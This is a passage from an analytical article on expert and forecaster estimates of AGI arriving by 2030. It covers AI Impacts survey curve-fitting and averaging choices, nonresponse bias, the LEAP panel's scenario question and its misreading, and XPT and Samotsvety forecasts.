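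Many respondents are less obliging. With only two adjustable numbers, a gamma curve can match two points exactly but not usually three. Adamczewski objects that the published analysis distorts people's stated views even at the points where we know exactly what they said. He also criticises the way it measures closeness. It minimises the squared error,

Σ (p − q)²,

where *p* is the probability the person gave and *q* the one on the curve. One respondent put 90% on year 150, and the fitted curve has 99.98% there. By squared error this is a miss of ten percentage points, about as bad as fitting 60% to someone who said 50%. But the person who said 90% left one chance in ten that the event would take longer than 150 years, and the curve leaves one in five thousand.

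Adamczewski prefers log loss,

−Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. In this example, the extra penalty for turning 90% into 99.98% is more than 25 times as large as for turning 50% into 60%. He estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for over 15% of respondents. The misses always fall on the 10% or the 90% answer, never on the 50% one. That ought to worry anyone interested in 2030, because the 10% answer is usually the one nearest to it.

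The combined curve hardly moved when Adamczewski refitted everyone's answers with log loss, then with other standard families of curves, and then with a proprietary family of his own that passes through all three points exactly. This is probably partly because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

### From many curves to one

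How to combine the curves matters a good deal more. Suppose three researchers give HLMI by 2030 a probability of 0.1%, 10% and 60%.

The mean is 23.4% and the median is 10%. Some statisticians recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability *p* to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* people and converts the result back to a probability. Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.111 and 1.5. Their product is 0.000167 and its cube root is 0.055, which converts to a probability of 0.055/1.055, or about 5%.

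The same three opinions yield 23% by the mean, 10% by the median and 5% by the geometric mean of odds, because the methods give the sceptic different weight. If the sceptic had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean and median would move by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.2%. That drop is sensible if the sceptic has good reasons for being a hundred times more confident, but a mistake if the extra zeros were only a way of saying "very unlikely".

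With ESPAI the second reading is hard to rule out. The AI Impacts FAQ discusses the concern that researchers are not practised at thinking in probabilities and may say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Many respondents typed 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero regardless of the other answers, so Adamczewski could not use it on the raw data. He tried it after trimming the answers, which means raising those below a floor to the floor and lowering those above a ceiling to the ceiling. The result depended heavily on the limits he chose. With limits of about 10% and 90%, it was close to the plain mean. In the example above, raising 0.1% to 10% gives 21%, not far from the plain mean of 23.4%.

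For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities on all respondents' fitted curves, combining the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups. Adamczewski takes the median instead, though he rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low". He does so because averaging probabilities at a given year and averaging years at a given probability produce different curves, while taking the median produces the same curve either way. For example, if half the researchers give more than 20% by 2048, their curves reach 20% before 2048, so the median probability for 2048 is 20% and the median year for 20% is 2048.

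For early dates, the median is lower than the mean because most respondents give small probabilities and a minority give large ones. In the fixed-years version of the HLMI question, the median probability for ten years ahead was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. For FAOL, the median was 0% and the mean was 6%. Linear interpolation to the end of 2030 gives a median of 7% and a mean of 13% for HLMI, and a median of 0% and a mean of 4% for FAOL.

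A planner with no reason to trust one researcher over another has a good argument for using the mean of their forecasts. The usual score for a probability forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If HLMI arrives by 2030, the three researchers above score 0.66 on average and their mean forecast scores 0.59. If it doesn't, they average 0.12 and the mean forecast scores 0.05. The mean forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, but the median can. At 10%, it would score 0.81 if HLMI arrived. The median's advantage is that a few wild answers can't move it, but nobody can yet check whether the high probabilities that a minority gives for 2030 are wild or well informed.

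Adamczewski also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight. The published method and his own compare as follows.

| Curve (2023 answers) | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation of the published FAOL curve gives 2110, while the paper gives 2116. If the merged curve rose in a straight line from zero to 20% in 2048, it would reach about 6% by the end of 2030. The curve's actual value for 2030 is probably lower, because a median curve that includes the FAOL answers starts nearly flat.

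The merged curve is less well known than the HLMI result, and few people quote the FAOL result. Of the first twenty articles he found citing the 2023 preprint, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and thirteen gave neither. Readers who know only one of the two dates therefore almost certainly know the earlier one, for HLMI.

In some polls, respondents say when they expect AGI without giving a probability, and the result is the share who chose each period. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, for example, 46.6% of respondents expected AGI within two years or thought it was already here. That share can't be used as a probability. If ten researchers each think AGI has a 45% chance of arriving by 2030, and each picks the period in which they expect it, all ten may well pick a later one, and the poll will show nobody expecting it by 2030. At 55% each, the poll will show all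 ten expecting it by then.

### How far apart the researchers are

The shaded band around the published curves, which is easy to misread, is a 95% confidence interval for the mean. Analysts compute it by repeatedly drawing new samples from the respondents and measuring how much the average curve varies. With thousands of respondents it varies little, so the band is thin. The band is thinner in the 2023 chart than in the 2022 one only because more people took part, and their views had not converged.

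Researchers' answers vary widely. In the fixed-years version, the 15th percentile of answers for the chance of HLMI within ten years was 0% and the 85th was 50%. In the other version, which asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the same percentiles were 7 and 50 years away. *2022 ai expert survey results*, a post about the previous round, reports that almost any combination of a year and a probability has some respondent who roughly endorses it. On the merged 2023 curves, a quarter of researchers gave HLMI less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

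Adamczewski thinks showing this range is the most valuable of his changes. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, so he shades only the middle half of them. He also suggests reporting two points on the combined curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

Some of this spread comes from question wording rather than disagreement. Two people with identical beliefs would give different answers if one was asked the fixed-years version and the other the fixed-probabilities version, and the merged data contain both. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might say expert opinion on the question is unstable and the survey measures that instability. Wording can't account for the whole range, though, because people who saw exactly the same question still gave answers from 0% to 50%.

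In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

### Why "every task" comes so much earlier than "every occupation"

The researchers' answers make one proposed explanation for the gap look weak, that only the HLMI question rules out disruption to science. The median fixed-years answers were a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 2% chance of FAOL. If the difference in wording were the main reason for this gap, respondents would have to put the chance of twenty undisrupted years at no more than about 7%. Few people who think a machine could do everything by 2043 can also be that sure of a war or collapse before then.

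The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 split into two groups, one with probabilities near zero and the other near 100%. The HLMI answers are skewed but never split like this. The split suggests that the FAOL date is later because a large group thinks the automation of all occupations is practically impossible this century, not because everyone adds sixty or seventy years to their HLMI forecast. That group's near-zero answers hold the average down even when the other group's answers approach 100%, which also explains the strange 80% date of 2843.

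It is not clear what that first group has in mind. The warm-up questions about particular occupations may influence them, since people who have just pictured the occupation hardest to automate may find it difficult to imagine every occupation being automated. Nothing in the HLMI question leads people to look for an exception, although "every task" excludes exceptions just as firmly.

A third set of answers gives some support to the earlier date. The survey asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At that pace, without acceleration, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Since 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% in the first, 19 years is more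 likely to be too long than too short. But the projection counts only progress within existing research areas, and a job such as plumbing may need things that no area is working on.

Even the HLMI figure may be too low as a probability of AGI by 2030. HLMI covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones, as thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey*. Anyone who thinks robots will lag behind software should give a higher probability to AGI that does only cognitive work, though the survey doesn't measure how much higher.

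### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers who received an invitation in 2023 did not take part, and about 90% did not in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that this makes the results hard to trust, since researchers who aren't concerned about AI may never have opened the survey. In principle, the effect could be large. If the respondents' average for 2030 is 18% and the other 85% would have averaged 10%, the average for everyone invited would be about 11%.

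A low response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. The AI Impacts FAQ cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, of similar size, got 4%. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample if the people who didn't respond differ from those who did.

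Some researchers declined the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it is that many. Even if 10% is right, and all of these people would have given HLMI by 2030 a probability of zero, the average would fall only from 18% to about 16.5%, assuming the other non-respondents think like the respondents.

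AI Impacts also looked up the gender and first degree of people who never replied. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. Correcting for this would change the 2030 average by about a third of a percentage point, even if women's forecasts were ten points lower than men's. People with a first degree from an Asian university responded at 84% of the overall rate. Because they expect HLMI sooner, their underrepresentation makes the published date slightly too late.

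Dropping out partway is a smaller problem. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

Most of the other checks in the FAQ concern the survey's results on human extinction and apply only loosely to dates. Grace shows, for example, that people who have hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give the same median risk as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists don't drive the risk figure, but little evidence about whether people who expect AGI soon are more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI. Sarma and colleagues raise the related possibility that surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

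According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI systems are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. Reminders and payments can't fix this, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and these companies have been publishing less and less at the venues it uses. Like their companies' leaders, these researchers know about unreleased systems but have a commercial interest in AGI seeming close.

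Nobody has the numbers needed to work out how much their absence changes the result. If they should make up a tenth of the sample, are entirely missing, and would give HLMI by 2030 an average probability of 50%, including them would raise the estimate from 18% to about 21%. That change is smaller than the difference between the results of the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions of the question.

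Better sampling would not make AI researchers skilled forecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes its respondents as experts in AI research who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Grace calls the answers rough estimates but defends them because every AI policy already depends on someone's guess about the future. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, which suggests that their guesses tend to underestimate the pace of progress.

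## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its questions about 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its standing panel, LEAP, in June 2025 to improve on the AI Impacts surveys. LEAP questions the same people about once a month, tells them in advance how it will settle most questions, and offers prizes for accuracy. AI Impacts draws a new sample of researchers for each survey, pays them the same whatever they answer, and has no way to score their forecasts of HLMI or FAOL.

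Two of LEAP's questions are relevant to AGI by 2030. One, from the first survey, is about 2030 but asks panelists for a share of votes instead of a probability. The other, from spring 2026, asks for the probability of AGI, but the earliest date in its published answers is 2039. Getting an estimate for AGI by 2030 from either question takes some arithmetic, and the two results look very different.

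### Who sits on the panel

By November 2025, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public had completed at least one of the first three surveys. The experts were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

The organisers wanted people whom a government would be likely to consult. In computer science, they invited highly cited researchers from several age groups and people who had written top-rated conference papers. They chose economists from the most-cited writers on AI and technology, and industry staff from the contributors to leading models and the engineers at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, they drew about five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks and similar groups. Invitees could nominate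 others, and the organisers asked them for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

Of the roughly 4,000 people on the four invitation lists, 280 (about 7%) completed a survey, a lower response rate than the 10–17% that AI Impacts gets. Industry was the hardest group to recruit, with 57 participants from a list of 1,640.

Respondents differed from the people invited in two ways that could affect their forecasts. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on risks from advanced AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Another difference was that 8% of respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting the answers, which brings the effective altruism share to 12% and the top-lab share to 16%. They also give each of the four fields a quarter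 of the total weight.

The weighting hardly changes the results, which is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists doesn't explain them. It is weaker evidence that the shortage of lab staff doesn't skew the results, because doubling the weight of the few who joined corrects for the shortage only if they think like the colleagues who didn't.

### How a monthly wave works

Each survey, or "wave", has five or six questions. For each question, panelists see background information, past data where there is any, and the rule for settling it. They give their forecasts and explain them in a few sentences. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a wave and the median superforecaster 90. An expert earns about $167 per wave, a superforecaster half that, and a member of the public $8.

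When an outcome will be measurable, the institute scores forecasts with rules under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. It also gives prizes for the best written explanations.

The panel surveys the same experts in each wave, and some drop out. The number completing a wave fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third.

The first three waves covered general AI progress, science, and the adoption of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, which covered AI's effect on AI research. The next three covered security, the economy, and robotics, and wave 8 covered AGI.

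### Slow, moderate or rapid

In its first wave, in summer 2025, LEAP described three ways AI might progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions are several pages long.

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months and creates new cancer cures |
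| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of eight-hour jobs | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | A Pulitzer-calibre novel, with a film adaptation |
| Management | Well-defined assistant tasks of up to an hour | Operational projects lasting several days | AI runs a publisher or film studio like a highly competent chief executive |
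| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |
| Household robots | They load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | They do it in any US home as fast as most people | They work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if the computing costs no more than a suitable professional's pay for the same time and the system is about as reliable as that professional.

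The "rapid" scenario is therefore a higher bar than LEAP's own definition of AGI, which allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a human and leaves out physical work. But panelists only have to choose the scenario that matches best, and the instructions say that progress may be fast in some areas and slow in others. If AI in 2030 is very good at office work but poor at physical tasks such as cooking, one panelist could reasonably choose "rapid" and another "moderate".

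On average, experts forecast that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". Superforecasters put the share for "rapid" at 14% and the public put it at 26%. This was one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts did. Experts disagreed widely about the share for "rapid", with a quarter of them putting it at 10% or less, a quarter at 30% or more, and one in ten at 50% or more.

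Panelists who expected fast progress mostly cited the steady gains from larger models and more computing power, and the possibility that AI will improve itself. Some doubters thought language models would need a fundamental change in technology. Others expected energy supplies, unreliable systems and, above all, robotics to hold progress back. One pointed out that self-driving cars had taken more than 15 years and over $100 billion and were still not everywhere.

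Some of the disagreement was about which scenario a forecast matched, not about the forecast itself. Two panelists cited the same trend from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. Both took it to mean that by about 2030 AI would handle tasks that take people weeks or months. One thought this "mostly seems like the moderate progress world", while the other thought it supported the rapid scenario, which to them "essentially describes AGI". The second panelist gave 2030 as their median date for AGI.

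A third panelist put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at about 35%, defining AGI as AI that can do all remote work at roughly human cost. These direct forecasts for 2030 come only from individual panelists, and the panel as a whole never forecast the chance of AGI by then.

### How the panel will settle the question

LEAP makes the panel itself the judge of whether the world in 2030 is closer to "moderate" or "rapid", because no instrument can measure this. In December 2030, the institute will ask panelists which scenario best matches AI progress by then. If 40% of them choose "rapid", someone who forecast 35% in 2025 would have missed by five points and someone who forecast 23% by seventeen, so the institute can reward the first more than the second. When Murphy and colleagues wrote their paper, they were still running experiments to choose the exact scoring formula.

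If the panel no longer exists by then, or its membership has changed a lot, the institute will recruit a substitute panel of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% industry staff and 10% economists. Only 22% of the experts who made the forecasts were computer scientists, but the different mix probably doesn't matter much, since the four groups' forecasts seldom differ significantly.

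Peer judgement lets the institute score forecasts on a vague but important question. Otherwise, forecasters could exaggerate without penalty, and nobody could learn in 2030 which panelists had been right. Peer judgement also separates people's forecasts from their own fixed opinions. Ezra Karger, one of the panel's organisers, gives the example of Bob, a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob may still be good at predicting what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him for it.

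Forecasts of the panel's vote are hard to interpret because they mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, the blogger titotal imagines two people who both forecast a 50% chance that the panel will settle on "rapid". One thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel to recognise it, while the other thinks the panelists will answer at random. The survey can't distinguish these two beliefs from their forecasts.

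### Why 23% is not the probability

In November 2025, the institute reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal worked out how much difference it makes.

Take someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They believe that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and that if it isn't, there is still a 20% chance. The probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then

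0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The survey instead asked what share of the panel would choose each answer. Suppose a person who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 19% if it doesn't. The average of these shares, weighted by the likelihood of each case, is 35%, which is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as titotal assumes. If it scores them by absolute error, the best answer is 19%, the share in the likelier case. The best answer therefore depends on a scoring formula that the person probably hasn't looked up.

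The calculation also runs backwards. If *a* is the share a panelist expects to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, *b* the share they expect otherwise, and *s* their answer, the probability they give to rapid progress is

p = (s − b) / (a − b).

An answer of 23% is compatible with all of these beliefs:

| Expected share for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
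|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 30% | 2% | 75% |

The last row is far-fetched, because it requires most of the panel to overlook AI that outperforms the best human workers. The first row is quite possible, because 22% of researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 said that AGI already existed. A panelist could sensibly expect a minority to choose the most dramatic option almost regardless of what happens.

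Many panelists probably didn't do anything like this calculation. The question takes up three and a half pages, most of them about the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what it asks. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, has said that he misread it. The organisers described it wrongly in two different ways. They had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because so many people misunderstood it. Anyone who gave their own probability of rapid progress answered the question that interests most readers, but nobody knows how many did this.

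The institute corrected the passage to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which is supported by several pieces of evidence. This is a fair defence of the report, and titotal concedes that the problem affects only one question out of eighteen. But that question is the closest to AGI by 2030, so readers who wanted a probability for it lost most of the report's relevant information.

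titotal suggests asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel they expect to agree with them if they turn out to be right. The institute could score the last two answers in 2030. The first would show what people believe.

### Whether "slow" is slow enough

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress and that panelists had no lower option. He puts the chance that AI will have the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. The scenario's household robots look especially optimistic. Metaculus users expect a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots expects to wait about a decade. If the lowest option is already ambitious, people may take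 it as the least they should expect and raise all their answers.

The institute's instructions partly address this. Panelists choose the *best* match, so a world that falls short of "slow" still counts as "slow". Opinions also differ widely on how ambitious the scenarios are. One panelist wrote in 2025 that even "moderate" was achievable with that year's technology, except possibly for the robots.

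The complaint has also become less convincing for software. In the slow scenario, AI does about half of eight-hour programming tasks by 2030. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR had found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% success. A model can complete longer tasks if the required success rate is only 50%, so this part of the scenario was already close, with more than four years to go.

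Bouchard's point about survey design still holds. Nobody gave a second group of panelists a list whose lowest option was set lower, so it is unknown how much the wording changed the answers. Wording had large effects in the AI Impacts survey, which is a reason not to assume that its effect here was small.

### Asking for the probability directly

A related study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. It used the same three scenarios for 2030, but asked 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how likely the world was to end up in each. An answer of 20% is therefore the respondent's own probability for that scenario, and doesn't depend on what they think of the other people in the survey.

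The average economist gave "moderate" and "rapid" a combined probability of 61.4%, and "slow" 38.6%. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, and views varied more within groups than between them. On LEAP, the average expert's forecast shares for "moderate" and "rapid" added up to 72%. The economists look more cautious, but the different question, different respondents and later date could each account for the roughly ten-point gap.

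The 61.4% is not a probability of AGI, because it includes the moderate scenario, in which AI is an effective collaborator but people still run the companies. Only the share assigned to "rapid" comes near AGI. The new question also has the same lowest option as the old one. Nobody will be able to score the answers, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. LEAP's question does have a judge, but unlike the economists' question, it doesn't show what panelists believe about AI.

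Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the US economy in each scenario. If progress is rapid, economists expect annual growth of 3.5% by 2050. They expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. The expert groups attribute about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. When no scenario is assumed, the median respondent in each group forecasts growth of 2.5%.

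The researchers found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. An economist who forecasts ordinary growth may therefore still think rapid AI progress by 2030 is quite likely, so growth forecasts are a poor guide to when someone expects AGI.

### From 2050 back to 2030

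In wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with conditional dates of 2039 (25%), 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The panel's published answers don't include a probability of AGI by 2030. The closest forecast is about software, where the median expert gave even odds that AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Wave 8 also asked when a rapid-progress scenario would arrive, but the institute left the answers out of its summary.

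Estimating the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 therefore requires an assumption about how the probability builds up before 2039. The end of 2030 was about 4.65 years away when the panel answered. If "2039" and "2050" mean the middle of those years, the probability reaches 25% after 13.15 years and 50% after 24.15 years.

One common choice for waiting times is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The probability of arrival within *t* years is

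F(t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ ),

where *m* is the median wait, σ controls how spread out the dates are, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With *m* = 24.15, the curve passes through the 25% point when σ is about 0.90. Then F(4.65) is 3.4%, and multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI comes this century gives 2.7%.

| Assumed shape before 2039 | By end of 2030, if AGI comes this century | Without that condition |
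|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, fitted to all three dates | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Lognormal, through the 25% and 50% dates | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Straight line from zero to 25% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Same chance every year | 9.7% | 7.7% |

The lognormal curves start almost flat, which suits someone who thinks several slow steps still separate present systems from AGI. The other two curves suit someone who thinks AGI could come in any year, including next year. The experts' answers don't show which view they hold. The only firm upper limit on the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 20%, and reaching it would require the median expert to see no chance of AGI arriving from 2031 through 2039. Assuming the same spread of dates as for the experts, the superforecasters' median of 2047 gives about 4% on the second lognormal curve.

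These figures are the experts' medians, and the averages could be much higher. If one expert in ten gave AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and the others gave it 3%, the median would be 3% and the average 7.7%. The panelists' explanations from the first wave show that some of them do hold such views.

Relying on peer judgement also lowers the figures. Panelists forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a company starts selling a system that qualifies. If the panel takes two years to agree, a system that arrives at the end of 2030 won't be recognized as AGI until the end of 2032. The second lognormal curve reaches 6.1% by then, more than double its figure for 2030. A forecaster who expects a long delay could think AGI fairly likely by 2030 and still give a late date.

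### Can both answers be right?

If 23% were the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030, it would be hard to square with a figure of 3% or even 8% for AGI, since the rapid scenario requires more than AGI does. A change of mind between the two surveys can't explain the gap, because both experts and superforecasters had come to expect more from AI. In wave 8, LEAP repeated a question from the first wave about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

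Reading the 23% as a share of votes removes most of the conflict. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 5% likely and that 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened. That expert would answer 23% if they also expected about 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress was slower. Some of those votes could come from panelists who think "rapid" is the closest match for a world with superb software and mediocre robots.

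The mismatch is therefore a reason not to use the 23% as a probability of AGI, and the wave 8 answers are the better starting point for an estimate from this panel. Their weakness is that any estimate for a date before 2039 depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

The next two waves used the 2030 scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Wave 10, which closed on 7 July, asked about benefits. The Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95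 after rapid progress. Neither report gives a new probability for the scenarios themselves, so readers have to supply their own to calculate an overall forecast.

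## Superforecasters, forecasting platforms and prediction markets

LEAP's published answers yield a probability for 2030 only after some arithmetic. Other forecasters have given one more directly, and their answers differ widely. In October 2022, the median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave AGI by 2030 a probability of 1%. Three months later, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety averaged 31%. In the second half of 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus worked out at about 51%. People ask these forecasters about AGI mainly because they all have good records on near-term events.

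### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran for four months in 2022. Its forecasters worked in teams through four stages of discussion, and each team wrote up its main arguments. The organisers offered incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

On whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, Hadshar gives these medians:

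| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

These groups are very small. At most 47 of the 169 participants answered, and the 9% is the median of five answers, so it is one expert's answer. The 2030 figures are the same among the people who also took a follow-up survey.

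Bostrom might take a while to accept that AGI had arrived, which would lower the figures. But forecasts were also low on the tournament's other AGI question, the checklist of four criteria. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 5% chance by 2035, so their probability for 2030 was below 5%. The experts' median date was 2046, with a 5% chance by 2029, so theirs was slightly above 5%. When Hadshar entered some of the superforecasters' other answers into a model of future computing power by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the result was about 3% for 2030.

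The forecasters disagreed in ways the medians don't show. One team wrote that a few of its members, judging by the latest language models, expected to see a system meeting the four criteria within a decade. Their teammates pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to allow for the obstacles.

The follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, mostly after ChatGPT's release. It did not ask about 2030. Its median probabilities of AGI by 2070 were 13% for superforecasters, 25% for all experts and 20% for domain experts. Both the definition of AGI and the date had changed since the earlier survey, so these answers can't show how ChatGPT affected forecasts.

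One question appeared in both the tournament and the survey. It asked whether world output would, in some year before 2100, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% afterwards. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only ten of the survey's respondents had answered the question in the tournament, while 58 answered it in the survey.

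The survey also asked about the same jump in output by 2070, this time calling it "transformative AI". The superforecasters said 3.8%, the experts 16% and the domain experts 15%. Each group gave the event a higher probability by 2070 than by 2100 (the domain experts' figure for 2100 was 5%), which is impossible if everyone answers consistently. Perhaps the label made people think about AI, while the plain question made them think about the history of economic growth. The wording changed the superforecasters' answer by about one percentage point, as much as their entire estimate for 2030, so that 1% is better read as "very unlikely" than as one chance in a hundred.

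### Samotsvety

Samotsvety earned its strong record mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. The research organisation Epoch asked the group for an updated AGI forecast, and Samotsvety's members met on 21 January 2023 to discuss it. Samotsvety (2023) published all eight individual answers, which few groups do. The group told its forecasters to follow the spirit of its definition of AGI, a very demanding Turing test, so that edge cases would not distort their answers.

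The probabilities for 2030 were 20%, 23%, 26%, 28%, 33%, 35%, 39% and 40%. Their mean is about 31% and their geometric mean of odds is 30%, both slightly higher than the 28% that 80,000 Hours quotes. The averaging method made a large difference in the survey of AI researchers, where many people answered 0%, but it hardly matters here because nobody gave an extreme answer.

The eight agreed much less about later dates. The year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060. Two left the 90% date blank because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving.

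On average, the group gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 31% chance by 2030. If AGI as they defined it has not arrived by the end of 2026, the passing of time alone lowers the chance by 2030 to about 23%. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, which would raise their forecast from 31% to about 37%.

Four months earlier, the group had given much lower probabilities. Samotsvety (2022), which collected forecasts partly at the request of the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, put the probability of AGI at 32% within 20 years (by late 2042) and 73% by 2100. In the January round, the average forecaster reached 50% in 2041. Nearly the same people took part both times, so a different choice of forecasters can't explain the change.

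They gave several reasons for it. They had spent more time on the arguments and had used the newest systems themselves. Some still gave weight to Laplace's law, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* years without the event, its probability within the next *k* years is

k / (n + k + 1).

If *n* is counted from 1956, when AI became a research field, it was 66 at the start of 2023. For the eight years to the end of 2030, the rule gives 8/75, or about 11%. The rule uses no information about AI except its age. The group had moved towards working through AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war, and this produced higher probabilities.

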